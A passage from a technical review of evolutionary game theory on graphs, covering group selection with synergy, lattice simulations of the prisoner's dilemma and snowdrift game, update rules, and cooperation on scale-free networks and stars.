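With synergy, a group's average payoff depends on who is next to whom, unlike in the donation game. Two cooperators and two defectors earn 2(b − c) in total if each cooperator is paired with a defector, and 2(b − c + d) if like is paired with like. If d is negative, sorting them into like pairs lowers their total payoff.

A graph does exactly this sorting. Using the probabilities from pair approximation, Cooney and colleagues calculate the average payoff on a regular graph, which simplifies to

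G_k(x) = G(x) + dx(1 − x)/(k − 1)

The payoff shift m does not appear here, because G_k counts the payoffs individuals actually receive. The formula is the same for all three update rules, because they lead to the same clustering under weak selection.

In the example, G₃(x) = x − 0.5x². A group with 75 per cent cooperators now earns 0.469 instead of 0.5625, while an all-cooperator group still earns 0.5. The peak has moved from 75 per cent cooperators to full cooperation. On any sparse graph the best share of cooperators is higher than in a well-mixed group, and it reaches 100 per cent if

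k ≤ (3 − 2x*)/[2(1 − x*)]

Since k must be at least 3, this is possible only if x* is at least 3/4, and the example just qualifies. With γ = 15/8 and α = −1, x* is 15/16 and full cooperation is best up to k = 9. (Both papers name nine neighbours as the limit for γ = 31/16, but the formula gives 17 for that value.)

Cooney describes this as a way to erase the shadow of lower-level selection, because the groups with the highest payoff can then also become the most common. But the graph does this only by lowering the payoff of mixed groups. The payoff of full cooperation does not rise, and the highest payoff any group can reach falls from 0.5625 to 0.5.

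### Very strong group competition

As λ grows without limit, the average payoff approaches that of an all-cooperator group, with or without a graph. The share of cooperators can still differ, because a mixed group may earn the same as an all-cooperator group. In the well-mixed example, the average payoff 1.5x − x² equals 0.5 at both x = 0.5 and x = 1.

The population concentrates at the lower of the two. Groups that start near full cooperation lose cooperators, pass through the mixtures with above-average payoffs and multiply there. Their share grows until their payoff falls back to the average of 0.5, when half their members cooperate. If they lose more cooperators, groups with higher payoffs replace them. Cooney had already noticed in the 2018 paper that the most common groups need not have the highest payoff if group payoff peaks at a mixture.

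On a graph the lower point is at

x = (k − 1)(γ + α)/[(k − 2)(−α)]

and if this is 1 or more, the population approaches full cooperation. The table shows the results for γ = 3/2 and α = −1.

| Neighbours k | Best share of cooperators | Highest possible group payoff | Share as λ → ∞ | Average payoff as λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.500 | 100% | 0.500 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 0.510 | 75% | 0.500 |
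| 5 | 83.3% | 0.521 | 66.7% | 0.500 |
| 10 | 78.1% | 0.543 | 56.3% | 0.500 |
| Well-mixed | 75% | 0.563 | 50% | 0.500 |

Giving each player three neighbours doubles the share of cooperators, from half to all, but the average payoff is the same in every row. Whether the graph helps therefore depends on whether success is measured by cooperation or by payoff.

These limits are more reliable than the thresholds because they depend only on what groups earn. The missing speed factor does not affect them, because multiplying the speed inside groups by a constant has the same effect as dividing λ by that constant, and the limits take λ to be arbitrarily large. The cost c does not affect them either, as long as γ and α stay the same and defectors keep their advantage inside groups.

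The limit is still an idealisation. Cooney warns that the equations for the graph assume weak selection inside groups, and that group competition may have to be weak too, so that both levels change at comparable speeds. Making λ large while keeping group competition weak would require even weaker selection inside groups. In a group of realistic size, chance would then change the number of cooperators more than selection does, and the model ignores chance.

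### More cooperators with a lower payoff

When λ is finite and above λ*, the average payoff in the example is 0.5(1 − λ*/λ). A higher threshold λ* therefore always lowers the payoff, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of cooperators. One case to consider is c = 1 and λ = 20, with the groups at their steady state.

| | Well-mixed groups | Death–birth, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold λ* (published) | 8.0 | 9.5 |
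| Average share of cooperators | 25% | 33% |
| Average payoff | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The shares come from the steady-state distribution of groups. For well-mixed groups, this distribution is proportional to x⁵(1 − x)/(1 + x)²⁹, which has a mean of one quarter. The graph sustains a third more cooperators, but it pairs them with each other, and negative synergy reduces what those pairs produce. The graph hurts when measured by either the threshold or the average payoff.

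Restoring the speed lowers the threshold on the graph to about 2.1 and raises the average payoff there at λ = 20 to about 0.45, well above the 0.30 of well-mixed groups. But the payoffs of individual groups do not depend on speed, so a more cooperative group can still earn less. A group on the graph with 75 per cent cooperators earns 0.469, while a well-mixed group with 50 per cent cooperators earns 0.5.

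Cooney and colleagues also plot the average payoff against λ for three and five neighbours. In the game they describe, the graph with five neighbours raises the payoff above the well-mixed level and the graph with three lowers it. Their text gives β = −1/5 for this game, but the caption gives β = −1/2. Only β = −1/2 fits the formulas, which give thresholds of 6.5 at k = 3, 5.89 at k = 5 and 6 for well-mixed groups. At β = −1/5, both graphs would raise the payoff. With the speed restored, both graphs also raise it at β = −1/2, and three neighbours raise it more than five do.

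## Lattices under strong selection: the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game

Almost all the thresholds given so far hold only under weak selection, when payoffs barely affect which strategies spread. Research on games on graphs began with strong selection. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a square grid who always copied the most successful player nearby, however small the difference in payoff. Cooperators survived in a game in which they would die out in a well-mixed population.

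Later simulations also used strong selection but changed the payoffs and the copying rule. In the snowdrift game, which is closely related to the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators are often rarer on the same kind of grid than in a well-mixed population.

### Nowak and May's grid

In Nowak and May's game, two cooperators earn R = 1 each, a defector playing a cooperator earns T, between 1 and 2, and S and P are both 0. Each player plays its eight neighbours and itself, and adds up the payoffs. Then all players simultaneously switch to the strategy of the highest scorer among themselves and their neighbours. Nowak's textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics* notes that such rules are deterministic, so the outcome depends only on the payoffs and the initial arrangement.

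If a fraction x of a well-mixed population cooperates, a cooperator earns x per game and a defector earns Tx. Cooperation therefore falls to zero for every T above 1. On the grid, cooperators can persist until T reaches 2. When T is between 1.8 and 2, the pattern keeps changing, but Nowak and May found that the share of cooperators settles at about 32 per cent from almost any starting arrangement.

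These payoffs are unusually favourable to cooperators because S equals P, so a player who faces a defector loses nothing by cooperating. In the notation used so far, the cost c is 0, b is T and the synergy d is 1 − T. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, point out that this "weak" prisoner's dilemma lies on the border with the snowdrift game. The donation game, where c is positive, is a harder test.

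### Straight edges and corners

Cooperators survive on the grid by forming clusters. According to the online tutorial EvoLudo, these clusters can expand along straight boundaries but are vulnerable at corners and along ragged edges. The payoffs explain both this pattern and the limits of 1.8 and 2.

Suppose a straight line separates a large area of cooperators from a large area of defectors. A cooperator on the line has five cooperating neighbours and also plays itself, so it earns 6. The defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. If T is below 2, the cooperator earns more, and the defector switches to cooperation. Every defector along the line does the same, so the line advances by one row and stays straight.

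Now suppose a three-by-three block of defectors is surrounded by cooperators. Each corner defector touches five cooperators and earns 5T. The best-placed cooperators nearby have only cooperators as neighbors and earn 9. The block grows from its corners if 5T > 9, or T > 1.8. When T is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators advance along straight edges while defectors advance from corners, and neither can eliminate the other.

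### Updating one player at a time

In 1993 Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that nothing makes everyone in a real population act at the same moment. They repeated Nowak and May's simulation on a 99 by 99 grid, starting with one defector in the centre. With simultaneous updating they got the same shifting pattern. When they updated one player at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same happened from any starting arrangement with at least one defector.

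The straight edge may explain this. If T = 1.9 and just one defector on the line switches to cooperation, the defectors on either side of it have four cooperating neighbours instead of three, so their payoff rises from 5.7 to 7.6. None of their cooperating neighbours earns more than 7, so they keep defecting, and the new cooperator soon switches back. Cooperators can no longer advance, though defectors can still spread from corners.

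Huberman and Glance also tried updating players one at a time using out-of-date scores. More cooperation survived when the delay was longer. They did not regard this as a defence of simultaneous updating, because the delayed version behaved differently in other ways.

Huberman and Glance's objection is correct for the game they tested, but it does not apply to most others. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, compared the two kinds of updating across a wide range of payoffs on a lattice with eight neighbours. When players copied a more successful neighbour with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff, both kinds of updating gave virtually identical results. When players always copied the best, the results differed mainly for T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3, a region that includes Huberman and Glance's game. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models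 of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, also report that cooperators survive under both kinds of updating if copying is probabilistic.

### The donation game on a lattice

Fu and colleagues simulated the donation game on a lattice where each player has eight neighbours. They placed a small square of cooperators in a population of defectors. At each step, one random player compared its total payoff with that of a random neighbour. If the neighbour had done better, the player copied the neighbour's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

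Cooperators could spread only if c/b was below about 0.15 (b/c above about 6.7). When c/b was below 0.06, they grew as a single area with strips of defectors inside it. Above 0.06, they split into many compact clusters. Near the limit, at c/b = 0.14, a cluster needed about 60 cooperators to survive.

Comparing this limit with the weak-selection thresholds for eight neighbours gives a surprising result.

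| Population and update rule | Selection | Required b/c |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | any | none is enough |
| Lattice, pairwise comparison | weak | none is enough |
| Lattice, pairwise comparison | strong | about 6.7 |
| Lattice, death–birth | weak | 8 |
| Lattice, imitation | weak | 10 |

Under pairwise comparison, the lattice does not help cooperation when selection is weak but can sustain it when selection is strong. These results use different measures. The weak-selection results, which are for large populations, give the conditions under which a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer. For strong selection, Fu and colleagues measured whether an existing cluster of cooperators spreads, which it can do without ever eliminating the defectors.

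The shape of the clusters probably explains the difference. Under weak selection, clusters grow and shrink almost at random, and the benefit of clustering cancels out under this rule. Strong selection quickly removes isolated cooperators and keeps the edges of clusters fairly smooth. Along a straight edge, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and a defector has three. The cooperator earns 5b − 8c and the defector 3b, so the cooperator does better when b/c is above 4. Real edges are never perfectly straight, which would explain why the limit in the simulations is higher than 4.

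Doebeli and Hauert argue that simulations with four neighbours roughly confirm the simple rule b > 4c. They translate this rule into c/(b − c) < 0.2, but b = 4c gives a ratio of one third. If 0.2 is the limit in their simulations, cooperation needs b > 6c, a considerably higher benefit than under the simple rule. They acknowledge that the range in which cooperators persist is small.

### A game in which some cooperation survives anyway

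In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each can shovel or stay in the car. Clearing the road gives each driver a benefit b, whoever does the work, at a total cost c. If both shovel, they share the cost. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c/2 | b − c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

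When b is greater than c, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, but the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, because shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Cooperators therefore have an advantage when they are rare. In a well-mixed population, the two strategies do equally well when the share of cooperators is

x = 1 − v, where v = c/(2b − c)

With b = 1.5 and c = 1, for example, v is 0.5 and half the population cooperates. The game is still a social dilemma, since everyone would earn more if all cooperated. Any benefit from a lattice has to be measured against 1 − v rather than against zero.

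In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli found that cooperation on lattices often falls below this baseline. In their simulations, as in those of Fu and colleagues, a player compares itself with a random neighbour. If everyone is everyone else's neighbour, this rule reproduces the replicator equation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the lattice. The lattice had more cooperation than the well-mixed population only when the cost was low. At moderate costs it had less, and at high costs cooperators disappeared.

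Roca and colleagues repeated the simulation with eight neighbours. The lattice started to reduce cooperation at v of about 0.15, where c is roughly a quarter of b and a well-mixed population has 85 per cent cooperators. Fu and colleagues estimate when cooperators die out from the payoffs of a lone cooperator among defectors. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1, the cooperator earns 8(1 − v) and each defector beside it earns 1 + v. These payoffs are equal at v = 7/9, or about 0.78, which is close to the extinction point in the simulations. A well-mixed population would still have 22 per cent cooperators at that value.

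With k neighbours, the same estimate gives v = (k − 1)/(k + 1). For four neighbours, v is 0.6, a value at which a well-mixed population has 40 per cent cooperators. By this estimate, sparser lattices eliminate cooperation at a lower v.

### Why cooperators form branches

Cooperators survive in compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma, but form thin, branching clusters in the snowdrift game. Doebeli and Hauert attribute the branching shape to the advantage of doing the opposite of one's neighbours.

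On a lattice where each site has eight neighbours, a single line of cooperators among defectors gets longer when v = 0.5. The cooperator at the end of the line earns 1 from the cooperator behind it and 0.5 from each of seven defectors, a total of 4.5, while the defectors just ahead of it have one cooperating neighbour and earn 1.5. In the donation game with c/b = 0.1, rescaled in the same way, the line gets shorter because the cooperator at the end earns 1 and the defectors ahead of it earn 1.8.

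Gaps between branches also tend to stay open in the snowdrift game. A defector with six cooperating neighbours earns 9, while a neighbouring cooperator can earn at most 7.5. In the donation game, the same defector would earn 6.8 and the cooperator up to 7, so the gap can close.

Fu and colleagues describe the shape of a cluster with a number between −1 and 1. They count how often the cluster's members interact with each other, subtract how often those members interact with defectors outside, and divide by the total number of interactions. A three-by-three block of cooperators scores 0.11, while a line of nine scores −0.56. In their simulations, clusters in the snowdrift game scored below zero when conditions were harsh, meaning cooperators interacted more often with defectors than with each other. Starting with a larger cluster made no difference, because even a lone cooperator could spread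 at any v below 0.78.

### How much depends on the copying rule

In 1996 Killingback and Doebeli found that a lattice promotes cooperation in a game equivalent to the snowdrift game. Roca and colleagues attribute the contradiction with Hauert and Doebeli's later result to the copying rule. Killingback and Doebeli, like Nowak and May, had players copy their highest-scoring neighbour, while Hauert and Doebeli had players compare themselves with a random neighbour.

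When Roca and colleagues used the same rule for both games, the lattice helped cooperation in both when the temptation T was low and stopped helping when T was high. In the snowdrift game, it stopped helping at v of about 0.15 if players compared themselves with a random neighbour, but at about 0.7 if they copied their most successful neighbour. Under the second rule, the lattice therefore increases cooperation over most of the range of v.

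This challenges two earlier claims. Doebeli and Hauert describe the harmful effect of lattices in the snowdrift game as robust to changes in the update rule. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, compared lattices with well-mixed populations across many games and found that space promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma over a small but important range of payoffs. Roca and colleagues report that Hauert also considered the effect of lattices almost independent of the update rule, but their simulations contradict this.

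They then simulated 10,000 players across the whole range of S and T, with R = 1 and P = 0. They also used random regular graphs, which have no spatial layout, to separate the effect of the lattice from that of having few neighbours. The well-mixed baseline was the replicator equation.

When players compared themselves with a random neighbour, structure barely affected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It increased cooperation in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and reduced it in the snowdrift game. When players copied their best neighbour, lattices with six or eight neighbours per player increased cooperation in all three games. Under this rule, a three-by-two block of cooperators could take over the population in some games, so the initial share of cooperators hardly mattered.

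Triangles, in which two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other, are important under strong selection. Roca and colleagues found that square lattices with four neighbours, which have no triangles, gave much the same results as random graphs with four neighbours. Lattices with six or eight neighbours have many triangles, and their results differed clearly from those on random graphs. However, triangles do not affect the weak-selection threshold for the donation game under death–birth updating.

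Triangles may not always help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert cite simulations by Hauert and Szabó in which cooperators persisted over a wider range of payoffs on random regular graphs than on lattices. They find this surprising because compact clusters are harder to form on random graphs. Roca and colleagues themselves mention a network of tightly connected groups with few links between them, which has many triangles but behaves like a lattice where each node has four neighbours. The number of triangles alone therefore does not predict the outcome.

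### Varying the intensity of selection

Roca and colleagues also varied the strength of selection directly, using a rule in which players sometimes copy a less successful neighbour. On a lattice with eight neighbours, weaker selection made the effect of structure smaller and more similar in size between the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. They conclude that weak selection largely suppresses the influence of structure, and that results from one extreme of selection strength should not be applied to the other.

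That conclusion may depend on their update rule, which is a form of pairwise comparison. Under weak selection, pairwise comparison never favours cooperation in the donation game, but death–birth updating can.

In *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) simulated death–birth updating on a 100 by 100 grid, with R = 1, T = 1.7 and S = P = 0. Under weak selection, the pattern looked like random drift, and soon only one strategy remained. When they made selection ten times stronger, cooperators and defectors coexisted in a constantly changing pattern. Fixation probability is a natural measure under weak selection, but the long-run share of cooperators is more informative when the strategies coexist.

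Outside weak selection, exact results are rare because mathematicians generally have to consider every possible arrangement of strategies. A population of 100 has 2¹⁰⁰ of these, or about 10³⁰. According to Wang and colleagues, exact solutions are feasible only for special structures such as stars, where one individual is linked to all the others. Even the weak-selection calculation has reached only about 5,000 individuals, while a laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000.

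### Communities and communication

The intensity of selection can also determine whether a network's communities help cooperation. Communities are groups with many links inside them and few between them. Wu, Rong and Yang (2014), in *Community structure benefits the fixation of cooperation under strong selection*, placed the donation game on a real co-authorship network of 379 scientists and 914 links. For comparison, they rearranged the links at random, which broke up the communities but left each scientist with as many neighbours as before.

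Wu and colleagues started each run with about half the players cooperating and recorded how often cooperation took over. At w = 1, where only payoffs determined who spread, cooperation took over more often in the original network than in the rearranged one. At w = 0.01, the result depended on how they chose players. When they chose players at random, the two networks gave almost the same results. When scientists who had written more papers played more often, communities made cooperation less likely to take over. Wu and colleagues conclude that communities hinder cooperation under weak selection, but their results show this only when some players are more active than others.

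They also call the rearranged network the "well-mixed case", but it is not well mixed, because players still have fixed neighbours, 4.8 on average. For a regular graph with that many neighbours, the imitation rule gives a critical b/c of about 6.8, whereas in a well-mixed population no ratio is high enough. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of communities, not of a sparse network as a whole.

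Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, use a well-mixed baseline. Their players can signal that they intend to cooperate before playing the donation game. Some always cooperate, some always defect, some take the signal into account, and some use it to deceive. The last two types have a small amount deducted from their payoffs for reasoning. In the well-mixed population, all four strategies were about equally common under very weak selection, so half the players cooperated. Two of the four strategies are cooperative, so chance alone would give the same share, and the result is not evidence that weak selection supports cooperation. As selection became stronger, defectors took over.

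On a lattice with four neighbours and strong selection, however, unconditional cooperators could not survive at b/c = 6 when the reasoning cost was too high for anyone to use signals. At intermediate reasoning costs, they survived alongside conditional cooperators. Because b/c is above the number of neighbours, the lattice alone would favour cooperation under weak selection and death–birth updating. Song and colleagues ran the lattice only under strong selection, so their results don't show whether signals would also help there under weak selection.

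The result also depends on which strategies the model includes. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, allowed all eight ways of signalling and responding. At low reasoning costs, the lattice maintained high cooperation down to a b/c of about 4.3, compared with about 7.7 in the four-strategy version. In a well-mixed population, players who never signalled and always defected remained the most common type.

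Random changes of strategy may matter more than the intensity of selection. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) reports that, under both weak and strong selection, cooperation is favoured when players never change strategy at random and defection is favoured when they often do. On networks where players have different numbers of neighbours, frequent random changes ruled out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at every intensity tested. This may be because random changes break up clusters before their members can benefit.

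### Players who choose the best reply

So far, players have copied others. If they instead chose the strategy that would earn them most given what their neighbours are doing, they would always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and no network could help cooperation.

In the snowdrift game, a player with k neighbours does best by cooperating if fewer than (1 − v)k of them cooperate. With eight neighbours, this means at most five for any v between 0.25 and 0.375. Because the decision stays the same across such ranges, the share of cooperators changes in steps as v rises. Sysi-Aho and colleagues found in 2005 that a lattice with best-reply players has more cooperators than a well-mixed population at some values of v and fewer at others. Roca and colleagues later tested many networks and found that best-reply players almost always behave much as they would in a well-mixed population. The exception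 was the stag hunt on a lattice, where the lattice helped cooperators if they started in the minority and hurt them if they started in the majority.

A third option makes the number of neighbours more important. In *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, Takesue (2026) lets players in a snowdrift game solve the problem for themselves alone. This costs a, which lies between the cost to each player of sharing the work and the cost of doing it all (between 1 and 2 if the shared cost is 1 each). The player gets b − a from every game whatever the partner does, but nobody else benefits.

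Takesue estimates when cooperation can take hold by considering a player with exactly one cooperating neighbour. Over k games, the player earns kb − (2k − 1) by cooperating, b by defecting and k(b − a) by acting alone. Cooperating earns the most if b > (2k − 1)/(k − 1) and a > (2k − 1)/k.

| Neighbours k | Benefit b must exceed | Cost of acting alone, a, must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
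| 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.88 |

With few neighbours, cooperation can compete with a lower-cost private solution but needs a larger benefit. In simulations with 10,000 players, these limits largely held when players always chose the best reply. The estimate is less reliable when b is large. For example, with four neighbours and b above 3, cooperation could survive even when acting alone cost less than 1.75.

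Takesue also simulated a well-mixed population. Extending the estimate to very large k would rule out cooperation for any a below 2, but cooperation still appeared in that range in the simulations. The well-mixed population needed a smaller benefit to start cooperating than players with few neighbours did, and it often reached a higher share of cooperators when the benefit was large. In an earlier study of the same game with copying, Takesue had found that networks widened the range of payoffs in which cooperators persist. With best replies, however, having few neighbours helps cooperation mainly when the cost of acting alone is low and the benefit of cooperation is high. This advantage shrank when players sometimes made mistakes. On a ring with b = 3.1, cooperation then emerged only gradually as the cost of acting alone rose.

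## Networks in which some have many more neighbours

Most of the graphs so far give everyone the same number of neighbours, but friendships, web links and scientific collaborations are far less evenly spread. The usual model is the scale-free network, in which the share of individuals with k neighbours falls as a power of k. In the most common version, this share is proportional to k⁻³, so individuals with 2k neighbours are one eighth as common as those with k. Most individuals then have few neighbours, while a few hubs have a hundred or more.

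In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that cooperation does much better on scale-free networks than on regular ones. Later work showed that most of this advantage depends on how the model counts payoffs.

### The result of 2005

Santos and Pacheco used Nowak and May's payoffs, with R = 1, T between 1 and 2, and S = P = 0. In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci repeated the simulations with 10,000 players who had four neighbours on average. Each player adds up its payoffs from all its neighbours, then compares its total with that of one random neighbour. If the neighbour has earned more, the player copies it with a probability equal to the difference in payoff divided by the product of T and the larger of their two neighbour counts.

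In a well-mixed population, this game leaves no cooperators for any T above 1. On regular graphs, cooperation practically disappears once T is above about 1.2. On scale-free networks, however, cooperators remain the majority up to T = 2. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) compared networks that differed in how unequal the numbers of neighbours were, and found that more inequality led to more cooperation in every dilemma they studied.

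The explanation is that a cooperating hub can earn more than its defecting neighbours. Suppose T = 1.5 and the hub has ten neighbours, five of whom cooperate. The hub earns 5. A defecting leaf, whose only neighbour is the hub, earns 1.5 and may therefore copy the hub. Each neighbour that does so adds 1 to the hub's income, which makes it even harder for a defector to earn more than the hub.

A defecting hub in the same position earns 7.5, even more than the cooperating one. But its neighbours copy it too, and each one that does lowers its income by 1.5. When only one cooperating neighbour is left, the hub earns 1.5. If that neighbour has two cooperating neighbours of its own, it earns 2, and the hub may copy it. A cooperating hub, by contrast, earns more when defecting neighbours copy it.

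Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, show this in a single run at T = 1.5. The last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 rounds, and the defectors around it soon followed. The reliance on hubs is also a weakness. When Tomassini and colleagues turned one to five cooperating hubs into defectors, cooperation failed to recover in about a sixth of the runs. Changing a few randomly chosen players had no such effect.

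### Adding up payoffs, averaging them or paying for links

The hub in this example earns more in total because it plays ten games and the leaf plays one. Per game, the hub earns 0.5 and the leaf earns 1.5. The table shows how the comparison changes if players compare average payoffs, or if each link reduces both players' payoffs by 0.5.

| How payoffs count | Cooperating hub, 5 of 10 neighbours cooperate | Defecting leaf | Who may be copied |
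|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over neighbours | 5 | 1.5 | Hub |
| Average per neighbour | 0.5 | 1.5 | Leaf |
| Sum, each link costs 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Leaf |

When payoffs are averaged, the leaf earns more than the hub even if all nine of the hub's other neighbours cooperate, because the hub then earns only 0.9. When each link has a cost instead, the hub in the table earns less than the leaf if the cost is above 0.39, and the threshold rises to 0.83 for a hub with nine cooperating neighbours.

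A cost per link subtracts a constant from all four payoffs. In a well-mixed population or on a regular graph, this changes nothing, so P can be set to zero there without loss of generality. On an unequal network with summed payoffs, it reduces the totals of those with more neighbours by more. Tomassini and colleagues found that subtracting 1 from every payoff reduced cooperation. Adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others.

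*Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) tested link costs on networks of 5,000 players with eight neighbours on average. The costs made no difference on a regular random graph. At a cost of 0.3, the scale-free network had more cooperation than the regular one only for T up to 1.4, and at 0.6 only up to 1.1. At a cost of 1, it had no advantage. At costs above 2, about half the players still cooperated after 5,000 generations, but only because those with few neighbours kept their initial strategies for a very long time.

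Averaging payoffs instead of summing them has a similarly large effect. Tomassini and colleagues found that it reduced cooperation to about the level of regular and random graphs. When Szolnoki and colleagues moved gradually from sums to averages, cooperation declined steadily. Hubs remained mostly cooperative until averaging was almost complete, but they changed strategy more often and so spread cooperation less reliably. With full averaging, strategies spread from players with few neighbours to hubs instead of the other way round.

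The original model also favours cooperators by starting with half the players cooperating and by setting S equal to P, as in Nowak and May's game. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, started with only defectors and let players occasionally change strategy at random. Summed payoffs still produced more cooperation than averaged ones, but the gap narrowed as the average number of neighbours rose from 4 to 16. In the donation game, cooperation survived only near the lowest benefits they tested, around b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11.

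Even with summed payoffs, unequal numbers of neighbours may not be enough to promote cooperation. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, an early reply to Santos and Pacheco, found that the answer depends strongly on the dynamics of the game. Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, describe a scale-free network that inhibits cooperation, which they attribute to the long distances between its members and the way it links older and newer ones. Santos and Pacheco themselves, with Lenaerts, conclude in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* that a fixed unequal network cannot sustain cooperation when the average number of neighbours is high. Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, found more cooperation on random graphs than on scale-free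 networks in some cases, and note that unequal networks did not help when people played the game.

### When a sum is the right measure

Either way of counting can be appropriate. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* distinguishes between kinds of help. In one, a person gives each neighbour b at a cost of c per neighbour, which is the donation game with summed payoffs. In another, a person makes one donation of b, divided among all neighbours, at a total cost of c that doesn't depend on the number of neighbours.

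The paper applies this distinction to a "rich club", in which a few central individuals are connected to everyone and the rest are connected only to them. Players use pairwise comparison, which never favours cooperation on a regular graph under weak selection. With six central individuals and a very large periphery, selection favours helping each neighbour separately if b/c is above 23. For donations divided among neighbours, the critical ratio approaches zero, so selection can favour donating even when the cost exceeds the benefit.

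The gains are very unequally distributed. In a network of six central and 100 peripheral individuals who all make divided donations, with b = 2 and c = 1, each central individual ends up with about 32.4, because every peripheral one gives it a third of a unit. Each peripheral individual ends up with −0.89, and the six central individuals together hold 184 per cent of the total gain. The network promotes cooperation by one measure, but most of its members would be better off if nobody donated.

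### Tracing two individuals back to a common ancestor

Simulations cannot show whether such results hold on untested networks. Allen and colleagues found an exact solution for any network under death–birth updating and weak selection, with payoffs averaged over neighbours.

The method traces strategies backwards in time. When an individual dies, a neighbour's offspring takes its place, and under very weak selection each neighbour is almost equally likely to be the parent. An individual's ancestry therefore follows a random walk on the graph, where each step goes to a random neighbour. When the walks from two individuals meet, they have reached a common ancestor, and the expected number of steps until then is the coalescence time.

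For two different individuals i and j, the first step moves one of the two walks, each with probability one half. The coalescence time τ(i, j) is therefore

τ(i, j) = 1 + ½ × [average of τ(h, j) over i's neighbours h] + ½ × [average of τ(i, h) over j's neighbours h]

and it is zero if i and j are the same individual. This gives one linear equation for every pair, or 4,950 equations for 100 individuals, which a computer solves quickly.

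Next, choose an individual with a probability proportional to its number of neighbours and take n random steps from there. The average coalescence time between the start and the end of this walk is tₙ. These are the t₁, t₂ and t₃ used earlier for regular graphs, where they stood for the time two individuals spend with different strategies. The critical ratio is

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

The times given earlier for a regular graph follow from the fact that two walks starting from the same place take N steps on average to meet again. After the first of these steps they are one step apart, so t₁ = N − 1. Another step uses up one more unit of time, so t₂ = N − 2. The next step uses up another unit, but a two-step walk sometimes returns to its start, and from there the walks take another N steps on average to meet. This adds N/k, so t₃ = N − 3 + N/k. With N = 100 and k = 4, the critical ratio is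 98/23 = 4.26, which matches the finite-size formula.

### Stars and joined stars

The most unequal network is a star, in which one hub is linked to every leaf and the leaves have no other neighbours. The table compares it with other networks.

| Network | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, N = 100, k = 4 | 99 | 98 | 122 | 4.26 |
| Complete graph, N = 100 | 99 | 98 | 98.01 | −99 |
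| Star, many leaves | 3 | 2 | 3 | infinite |
| Two stars joined at their hubs, many leaves | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2.5 |

On a star, a walk alternates between the hub and a leaf. Both one step and three steps lead from the hub to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub, so t₁ and t₃ are equal and the critical ratio is infinite. Neither helping nor harming can then make up for its cost.

The same result follows from the payoffs, without random walks. If a leaf dies, the hub always fills the place because it is the leaf's only neighbour. If the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it. They have all played only against that hub, so a defecting leaf has a higher payoff than a cooperating one, whatever the hub's strategy was. This is true in every prisoner's dilemma and at any intensity of selection. Summing payoffs does not help cooperation either, because the hub never competes with a leaf. The hub's high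 payoff mattered in the simulations of Santos and Pacheco because there a leaf compared its payoff with the hub's before deciding whether to copy it.

Linking the hubs of two stars changes the result because the stars then, in effect, compete as groups. Suppose one star contains only cooperators and the other only defectors. If the defecting hub dies, the cooperating hub, which earns close to b − c per game, competes for its place with defecting leaves that earn nothing. If the cooperating hub dies, its own leaves, which earn b − c, compete with a defecting hub that earns almost nothing. In both cases the cooperators have the advantage whenever b exceeds c. Defectors still have the advantage inside a mixed star, so the threshold for b/c is above 1.

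With one leaf each, two joined stars form a line of four individuals, and the critical ratio is 4. It drops to 2.67 with ten leaves each and to 2.5 with very many. Joining a leaf of one star to the hub of the other gives 3, and joining two leaves gives 2.8. (A figure in the paper has 3 for two leaves, but its derivation gives 2.8.) If m large stars all have their hubs linked to each other, the ratio is

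(b/c)* = (3m − 1)/(2m − 2)

which is 2 for three stars and approaches 1.5 as the number of stars grows. That is less than the average number of neighbours, which is close to 2 when each star has many leaves.

A single star can also support cooperation if its leaves are linked to each other. The ratio is 8 for a large star whose leaves are linked in pairs, and about 7.7 when the leaves form a ring around the hub. But *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* reports that the ratio is negative when this wheel-shaped network has eight or fewer individuals.

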